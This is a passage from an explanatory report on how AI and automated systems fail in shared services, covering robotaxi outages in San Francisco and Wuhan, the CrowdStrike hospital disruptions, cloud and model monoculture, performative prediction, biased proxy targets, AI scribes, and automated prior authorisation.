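| Fleet managers | Their computers lose power | They suspend the service after the streets have filled |
| Responder hotline | The phone line goes dead | Staff answer too late to clear a path for an ambulance |

The hazards in the middle column are real, but those in the right-hand column are much closer to what happened. A careful FMEA team could also have listed late replies, but the method would have encouraged the team to judge them by their effect on one car. With STPA, analysts explicitly consider timing and circumstances, so they would have been more likely to find the problem. STPA would not have shown how long the waits could become, which takes a calculation like the one for the invented fleet.

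Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more than other methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind past service problems. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but it made this judgement in hindsight, which makes any method look better.

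Waymo had used both methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that STPA may be better at spotting dangerous interactions. It is unclear whether the company's engineers applied it to the remote staff and the whole fleet or mainly to the car. Their analysis may also have been right when they did it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. The invented queue behaves the same way, since 20 agents can handle 100 cars but not 800. A company therefore has to repeat the analysis as its fleet grows, even if the cars stay the same.

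Neither method guarantees a complete list. FMEA depends on engineers thinking of every important failure, and STPA depends on them including the right losses and controllers. For example, a team that diagrammed only the car and its remote agents would leave out the ambulance and the 911 dispatcher on hold.

### Was the blackout foreseeable?

Waymo described the outage as a "novel challenge" for its fleet, but Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios: "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time."

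Koopman and Cummings were commenting with hindsight, but there had been specific warnings before the blackout. In a paper dated October 2025, two months earlier, Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley called for emergency planning for overwhelmed remote assistants and cars blocking the road. According to Fortune (2025), San Francisco's transport and fire officials had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping in traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. The hotline had also failed before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

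It was foreseeable that a widespread power cut would lead to more questions than the remote staff could handle, although nobody could have predicted the date of the substation fire or exactly how many cars it would stop. Smith and Wansley had foreseen an important part of this sequence. Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company could perhaps have acted even earlier, because by 3 pm, two hours before the surge in requests, it knew that its own buildings had no power.

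### Drills and changes since the blackout

A drill can reveal problems that a written analysis misses, such as a hotline that nobody has time to answer. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. It also wanted the state to require tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency, and road exercises where needed. Cummings and Koopman also wanted companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The proposed drills resemble the constant emergency rehearsals that the Berkeley researchers admired on aircraft carriers.

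Waymo has made several changes, including an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, and its product manager Chinmay Jain said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Marking blackouts is probably the most valuable change, because it removes the requests instead of trying to answer them faster. But it also removes a safety check, so it relies on the cars' software handling dark junctions well without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but an agent may have confirmed some of them.

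Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not give supervisors a staffing figure. It also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices directly to its software. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That should help an ambulance crew reach Waymo, but someone still has to move the car.

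A blackout marker does not help in other emergencies. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). On 18 November, several cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo then paused its service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The company agreed to pause service before the next storm, five days later, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

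Stopping early keeps the cars from blocking the streets, but it works only for predictable emergencies, not earthquakes. It also takes transport away when people may need it most. During the blackout, one resident whose train station had closed got to the airport by calling an Uber with a human driver. If driverless taxis replace most of those drivers, a city that clears the taxis from the roads for safety will leave more people with no way to travel.

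## Shared systems and the failure of many services at once

A city that depends on one company's driverless taxis can lose all of them at once. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several parts or sites that engineers expected to fail independently. The substation fire that caused the San Francisco blackout was a common-cause failure. Redundancy protects a service only against faults that do not affect all the copies at once. If one of an infusion pump's two flow sensors clogs, the other can still measure the flow, but both will stop if they share a battery and it dies.

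### What a second copy is worth

Engineers often estimate the damage from shared faults with the beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry adopted in the 1970s. Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each fails with probability q. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other one:

chance that both fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 uses and they share no causes of failure, both fail together once in a million uses. If 10% of each channel's failures are shared, the chance that both fail together is 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)², or about one in 10,000, which is about 100 times higher. A third channel barely helps, because a shared failure still disables every channel. Cutting the shared fraction, β, to 1% helps much more, lowering the chance to about one in 91,000.

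β is hard to estimate for learned models because engineers rely on records of past failures, which are scarce for these models. They don't need records for two copies of the same model, which usually give the same wrong answer to the same input, so β for that kind of error is close to 100%. A hospital that runs its diagnostic model on two servers is therefore protected if one server breaks, but not if the model makes a wrong diagnosis.

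Programs written separately also share faults. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some inputs were hard for all the programmers.

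### The Wuhan outage

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go, and Wuhan is its largest market. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped in the middle of the road. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next day, they reported no injuries and said they suspected a system failure. The widely quoted figure of at least 100 cars came from a traffic police officer in a news video, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

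*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of the traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

"System failure" could describe almost any fault, and later accounts of the cause are less certain than the police timeline. An automated message in the passenger's car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the fault was more likely in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers than in the driving software. In July, 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost their link to the cloud and stopped where they were, but it named no source. As of early September, Baidu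 had still not published the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

A lost link, unlike a broken sensor in one car, would explain why so many cars stopped together. Other shared faults could have the same effect, and FintecDaily reports that a map fault had already interrupted Apollo Go's service in August 2024. If the link did fail, the cars' fallback was badly chosen, since Waymo says its own cars can still pull over when they lose theirs.

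The consequences of Baidu's outage reached its competitors. Bloomberg reported on 29 April, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. The pause prevented companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Edge Singapore). Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard). Pony AI and WeRide, two rival operators, said their existing services were running normally.

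Some cities had begun issuing licences again by late July, after an industry-wide review, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which also cites unnamed people. By 3 August, people could hail Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Stopping the whole industry's growth because of one company's fault would be easier to justify if other companies' cars had the same weakness, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did without a published cause.

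### How far one faulty update spread

A failure in ordinary software has been measured better. CrowdStrike's Falcon program protects large organisations' computers from attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed Windows computers by making Falcon look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed, and staff had to repair them by hand.

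Those devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%, on the day of the update. The researchers were already checking every few hours whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded, to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment.

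The researchers then tried to identify the 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They judged 239 to be directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

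CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they used Falcon or whether their systems were down. This is a fair criticism of the 34% figure. One of the two scanning methods flagged a hospital when its number of responding addresses moved unusually far from its recent average, which can also happen on an ordinary day. The other method, which checked the connections through which hospitals share patient records, is harder to dismiss. It found an average of 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 on the day itself and 10.5 a day afterwards, and it is hard to think of another cause for a jump that large.

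Neither method measures how many patients were harmed. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals saw little or no effect, while others delayed procedures or sent patients elsewhere. Some local emergency call centres were also down, so the fault affected hospitals whose own computers were working.

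### Cloud companies beneath banks and AI providers

Many services now run in the cloud, on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's website. Exactly a year later, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted online services across Europe, according to Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026). Customers of the digital bank Revolut had trouble withdrawing cash and making transfers. A source close to the matter blamed this on Google's failure, according to Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026).

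AI companies are cloud customers too. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital might pay for two AI models from different developers, one as a backup, and lose both because they run in the same cloud. To check for this, it would have to ask each developer where its models run, and the answer may change.

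Outages that happen close together may have separate causes. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, described a run of outages that November, and טרבלסי (2026), in *רצף חסר תקדים*, listed disruptions at Microsoft, in aviation and at Apple within a week. Large outages are frequent enough that some weeks will have several by chance.

Sharing a system can also reduce total downtime. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own servers, which are down for 20 hours a year, while a shared cloud would be down for five. Moving to the cloud cuts the total from 2,000 hospital-hours of downtime to 500, but all 100 hospitals are now down at the same time. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital, but if every hospital in a region is down, they have nowhere better to go. The cloud is safer if harm grows in proportion to the number of hospitals down at once, but it may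 not be if harm grows much faster.

Dependence on a few cloud companies is already high. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية.

### The same mistake about the same people

A shared model can harm people without any outage. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same model, or with models so similar that they make the same errors.

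Suppose three hospitals each miss 10% of patients with a certain heart condition. If their errors are independent, a patient who visits all three has a one in 1,000 chance of being missed every time. If all three use the same model and the patient's test results stay the same, the chance is one in ten. Each hospital's accuracy is the same in both cases, so no hospital would discover the difference by checking its own results. The same arithmetic applies to someone who asks three banks for a loan.

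Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can also make decisions worse on average. In their mathematical model, companies take turns choosing job applicants. Each company does better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the others do, but when they all switch, they may all end up with worse hires than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgement. When every company uses the same ranking, the second company doesn't reassess an applicant the first one overlooked.

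Services that buy AI models from different suppliers may still fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, so 60% is not an estimate for diagnoses or loans, but the result suggests that two chatbots may not give independent opinions.

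How much monoculture matters depends on whether people can try another provider. Loan applicants often try several banks, but patients with sepsis rarely have time to go to a second hospital. For these patients, the danger is that many hospitals overlook the same kind of patient, as could have happened with Epic's first sepsis model. Sharing that model also had an advantage, because the University of Michigan's findings about it were useful to every hospital that had it. Hospitals that retrain a shared model on their own patients probably make its errors less similar from one hospital to the next, though nobody has measured by how much.

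### Banks and markets

Regulators have paid more attention to shared AI in finance than in most other sectors. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned that AI could make financial firms more dependent on a few suppliers and more likely to act alike in markets. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concerns in April 2025.

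In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms, the three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most common AI model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named. A bank with two data centres may still have only one fraud detection supplier. If that supplier fails, the bank has to choose between letting payments through unchecked and holding them up, and other banks that use the same supplier may face the same choice that day.

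A more speculative risk is that separate systems will make similar decisions. For example, 20 lenders might use credit models trained on data from years of low unemployment. Each lender could survive a few bad loans, and each would expect to raise cash if necessary by selling assets to the others. In a recession, all 20 would discover that they had underestimated defaults and want to sell at once. Because the lenders had all made the same mistake, the buyers each was relying on would be selling too, and prices would fall further.

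Something like this happened without modern AI in August 2007, when US hedge funds with similar statistical trading strategies lost heavily within a few days as they sold the same shares. No comparable case has yet occurred with newer models. Few British firms expect to let AI agents trade soon, but that is weak evidence about how similar today's strategies are, because firms already use older forms of machine learning to trade. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring such risks.

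### Electricity, water and deliberate attacks

Power stations and waterworks use operational technology, computers that control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers. In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure equipment can keep running safely when an AI system fails. They also warned against letting large language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

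One of their recommendations is to send data to an AI system without letting the system send commands back. A waterworks can share its pump readings this way. If the AI then fails, operators lose a forecast but keep control of the pumps. The drawback is that a person has to act on the forecast, which removes some of the speed that made automation attractive. The advice is sound, but it doesn't measure how dependent utilities have become.

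The other services also all depend on energy. The London failure began in the electricity supply and disrupted a bank's cash withdrawals. If a grid operator runs its demand forecasts in the cloud, a power cut could stop the data centre, and losing the forecasts would make the power cut harder to manage. Data centres have backup generators that usually prevent this.

Connections like these also let a single intrusion reach further. The beta-factor model treats shared failures as accidents, but attackers deliberately look for shared weaknesses. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted 50 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments, although the health service was not its initial target. Disruption from an attack can also last much longer than disruption from an accident. When an attack forces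 a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, while the typical record-sharing outage in the CrowdStrike study lasted about five hours. But attacks are not the usual cause of cloud outages. Haranas attributes the major ones of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

### What the remedies cost

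Using different operating systems limited the damage from the CrowdStrike failure. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. But a hospital with two kinds of computer needs staff who can maintain both, and one with two diagnostic models has to validate both, which is hardest for small hospitals. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also suggests that organisations have a weak incentive to choose different models. A hospital or bank that picks a less common and slightly less accurate model bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to people whom other organisations have turned away or overlooked.

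Local operation protects against a broken connection. The final draft of China's new driving standard requires cars to handle a lost link or failed remote assistance with their own onboard systems, according to 凤凰网. The standard takes effect in July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). If a lost link did stop the cars in Wuhan, this requirement addresses the problem. Local operation would not have stopped CrowdStrike's update, which crashed computers inside the hospitals. Local copies of one program all have the same faults, so the timing of fleet-wide updates matters a great deal. Local operation also requires servers and technical staff that some rural hospitals lack.

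More staff can help with some shared failures. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, Shanghai has required one remote safety officer per test or demonstration vehicle since October 2026, or one for every three with special approval. A fleet of 300 cars would therefore need at least 100 officers on duty, compared with about seven at Waymo's ratio, although the two jobs are not identical. That many officers would prevent most queues, but they can do little for a car they cannot connect to.

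The same rules require a company to send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. This is easy for one car, but if 100 cars stop across a city at once and each crew can reach only one in that time, the company needs 100 crews, who would otherwise have almost nothing to do.

Manual fallback is the most general remedy, because paper works whatever has gone wrong with the computers. However, Tully and colleagues noted that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without computers and that doing so makes medical errors more likely. Manual fallback also becomes less useful the longer the failure lasts. If a department sees 100 patients a day but can handle only 70 on paper, a five-hour failure leaves about six patients waiting, whom staff can see that evening or send to a neighbouring hospital. After 24 days, 720 patients are waiting. The neighbouring hospital could not absorb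 that many, and it may have its own backlog if it bought the same software.

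## How people and institutions change around an AI system

Doctors, managers and insurers change what they do in response to an AI system, and the effects build up while the software runs normally. This makes them harder to notice than a computer failure, which a hospital detects at once. Coldicutt argues in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety* that technical checks alone miss such wider effects.

### Predictions that change the outcome

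Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 hospital patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating within a day. Doctors treat them early, which halves the risk, so 20 deteriorate instead of 40. The model was right and the treatment worked, but the model looks inaccurate in the hospital's records because it predicted twice as many deteriorations as occurred.

Retraining on those records makes things worse, because the new model learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 30%, the next 100 go untreated:

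| Version of the model | Predicted risk | What doctors do | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Treat early | 20 of 100 |
| Retrained once | 20% | Wait | 40 of 100 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Treat early | 20 of 100 |

This would look to the engineers like drift caused by new patients or new scanners. Each time they retrained the system to correct an error, the retraining would cause another.

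In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this problem performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model m with the lowest average loss on cases from a fixed source, D. In performative prediction, the source depends on the model:

ordinary loss of m = average loss of m on cases from D

performative loss of m = average loss of m on cases from D(m)

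D(m) stands for the cases that arise once people use model m. Model m is stable if no other model fits D(m) better, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The four researchers proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. In the hospital example, a small change in a score near 30% can determine whether a patient is treated, and retraining never settles.

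A prediction can also be accurate and harmful. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, even when predictions strongly affect events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a model might predict that a patient with a brain injury will die. If doctors withdraw intensive care in response, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct, even if the patient could have survived.

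Social scientists such as Robert Merton and Herbert Simon discussed the general effect in the 20th century, so it was foreseeable. It is harder to detect in a particular hospital. Recording who received treatment helps only if some similar patients went untreated, so a hospital that treats every flagged patient could retrain the model for years without finding the cause of its errors.

### A stand-in for the real goal

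Many US health systems offer care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm that chooses patients for these programmes. Need for care is hard to measure, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year.

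The researchers examined scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. They checked that the programme had not changed patients' health enough to distort the comparison. The algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified someone for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year because they received less of it, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were.

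The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing this gap raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones, using health data that no model would have in advance. The researchers also trained their own models, which give a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band.

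The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to replace the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. Under the old target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This shows that developers can sometimes fix a bad proxy without inventing a new method, although these figures don't measure how many more sick patients then received help.

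This bias could have been found before release, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. But the industry judged such algorithms by how well they predicted costs, so its tests relied on the same assumption as the developers. Independent researchers found the bias, but only with unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' health records. They published their results about four years after the last scores they studied.

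### Work that moves or grows

Computerised prescribing showed how software can create new errors while preventing old ones. Studies had reported that it cut medication errors by up to 81%. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) looked instead for errors that it made more likely. They interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed hospital, surveyed 261 junior doctors and identified 22 types of error risk.

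One risk came from the way the screen listed drugs. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10-milligram units, the screen showed 10 milligrams, and some doctors took this for the usual minimum dose, which was really 20 or 30. In the survey, 73% of the doctors had used the display in the previous three months to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug. Another risk arose because staff put reminders to renew antibiotics on paper charts, while doctors now placed orders electronically. In the survey, 83% of the doctors had seen gaps in antibiotic treatment because of late renewals.

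American Medical News (2005) reported critics' objections that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the study covered a single hospital, which no longer used it. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages elsewhere. The study also recorded risks rather than injuries, so it cannot show whether computerised prescribing did more harm than good. But decades of research on how people use machines had already given reason to expect side effects like these, and the hospital had been using the system for about five years when the study began.

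AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are a more recent example. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 doctors. With one of them, the time spent on each note fell by 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in the control group, according to the trade magazine 24x7. That 23-second difference saves less than eight minutes over 20 notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a larger, non-randomised study of more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians. It found no significant difference between the two groups in time spent on records outside working hours.

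AI scribes may help in ways that time measurements do not capture. In a randomised trial with 66 clinicians, they reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report better eye contact with patients as soon as they stopped typing. They also found a draft in which the Dutch for "patient reports no fun" appeared in place of the heart drug nebivolol.

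A doctor with an AI scribe writes less but has to check more, and people are often poor at catching a machine's mistakes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The failure rate depends heavily on the standard used, and in a sample of notes it ranged from 28% to 97%. A scribe company's own study, which the paper cites, found invented content in 31% of AI notes but also in 20% of doctors' notes.

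Some of these errors were visible before doctors began using the products. When Ontario tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations, nine made up information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the province had approved the vendors even though its evaluators had seen inaccurate notes from most of them. The auditor checks progress on its recommendations after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). The government said it had already acted on some of them.

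Simulated consultations could not have revealed how AI scribes affect billing. US insurers often pay more for a visit if the notes show that it was complex, and a scribe records details that a busy doctor leaves out. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted scribes with 867 who did not. Adoption was associated with about $3,044 in extra billing per doctor each year, partly from 0.8 more visits a week. Insurers did not reject a larger share of claims. The study could not determine whether the higher bills reflected more care, more complete notes or exaggeration.

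Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure of $1,004 a month per clinician at another health system, but that figure comes from a scribe vendor's report. Higher billing was foreseeable, because hospitals already used software that prompts doctors to add diagnoses. In San Francisco, researchers detected higher billing by comparing records from before and after adoption. They published the result almost two and a half years after the first doctors got access.

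### When both sides automate

Insurers have begun to respond. In October 2025, Cigna started automatically reducing many claims for complex visits by one payment level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). A doctor without an AI scribe may face the same cuts without having benefited from one. Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural or independent.

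The same thing is happening with prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. In a 2024 survey of large US health insurers, 37% used AI for this, according to Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*. Hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals. Each tool can make its owner's work cheaper while the total cost rises:

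total cost = requests × rounds per request × cost per round

A round of submission and review costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. If AI halves that to $35 but the average request goes through three rounds instead of one, the cost per request rises to $105. The patient may also wait longer for treatment.

At a Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop in January 2026, several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems kept sending each other messages about the same request. These accounts are anonymous, and Mello and colleagues say there is still little concrete evidence about how widely insurers and providers use such tools or how well they work. Each side's incentives made such a costly exchange foreseeable, but a developer testing an insurer's tool on its own would not see the hospital's replies. The evidence so far comes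 mainly from staff who noticed the extra messages, so nobody knows how long the problem went undetected.

Some tools predict which refusals an insurer would reverse on appeal. If hospitals appeal only where the insurer has reversed refusals before, an insurer that rarely does so will face fewer appeals. Mello and colleagues warn that this gives insurers an incentive to keep refusing. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans available mainly to older Americans, only 12% of refusals are appealed, but 82% of those appeals succeed. The unappealed refusals may be better justified, but a model trained on past appeals would have little data on them.

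Hospitals report longer waits under a government pilot of AI-supported prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. It is hard to tell from these early data whether AI contributed to the delays, because traditional Medicare had not historically required prior authorisation and the new approval step alone could cause them.

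Automation can also reduce disputes if it gives both sides the same information. The health services company Optum and the Cleveland Clinic reported 68% fewer refusals caused by missing information and 88% fewer appeals in a pilot of automated drug approvals. The figures are self-reported, and disputes over missing paperwork are the easiest to remove. Insurers and doctors would still disagree about whether some treatments are necessary.

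### Finding these effects early

A hospital can rarely train all its staff on a new tool at once, so it can choose at random who gets it first. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes how researchers did this in the trial with 66 clinicians, who received scribes in three waves of 22. Those still waiting could be compared with those who already had one. In San Francisco, doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their billing.

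Random assignment also helps when predictions change outcomes. If a hospital shows alerts for a randomly chosen half of its patients, it can learn from the other half what happens without them. Withholding alerts is much easier to justify before there is good evidence that they help.

Small trials can miss rare harms. If an AI scribe's errors seriously injured one patient in every 50,000 visits, 66 clinicians who each saw 60 patients a week would see one such injury about every 13 weeks on average. A single case might not reveal its cause. The 238-doctor trial lasted only two months at one medical centre, and the researchers called for longer studies at several institutions, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

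A small rollout is also unlikely to show how other organisations will respond. An insurer would not rewrite its payment rules because 66 clinicians started using AI scribes. Researchers could study such responses by introducing a tool to whole regions in random order, or regulators could track billing and approval times as adoption grows. Both methods are slower than a hospital trial, and introducing a tool by region requires competitors to cooperate.

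Hospitals can catch some of what trials miss by investigating errors that staff report. However, Relias Media's *Study* reports that Koppel considered error reporting patchy and advised quality managers to watch staff use the system on the wards. Staff are also unlikely to report a sick patient whom a care programme never contacted, because they have no incident to describe.

Random audits do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing recordings of consultations with the notes doctors signed. A health system could similarly check a risk score by comparing patients from different groups who have the same score to see whether one group is sicker. If the developer of the care-management algorithm had done this with its own data, it could have found the bias before any hospital used the scores.

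## General-purpose models and agents in services built for fixed tools

A hospital can audit a risk score because the score estimates the same risk for every patient. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single task to audit. A doctor might use it to summarise a referral letter and check a drug dose, while a patient might ask the same model whether chest pain can wait until Monday.

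This flexibility lets a language model make sense of a note full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes, which an older program might reject or misread. But hospitals, banks and regulators designed many of their safety checks for tools with fixed inputs and one stated use, and those checks work less well on a model that accepts almost any input.

### Why testing gets harder

A form with 20 yes/no boxes has about a million possible combinations of answers, and a computer could test them all. A typed description of symptoms has no such limit, and the meaning of each message in a conversation depends on the messages before it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledged this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch,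 2026) quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test that asks each question once. It might always fail the same tenth of the questions, or it might fail every question one time in ten. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would change nothing in the first case, but in the second it would cut the error rate to about 2.8%, if the attempts are independent. Testers have to repeat the questions to tell the two cases apart.

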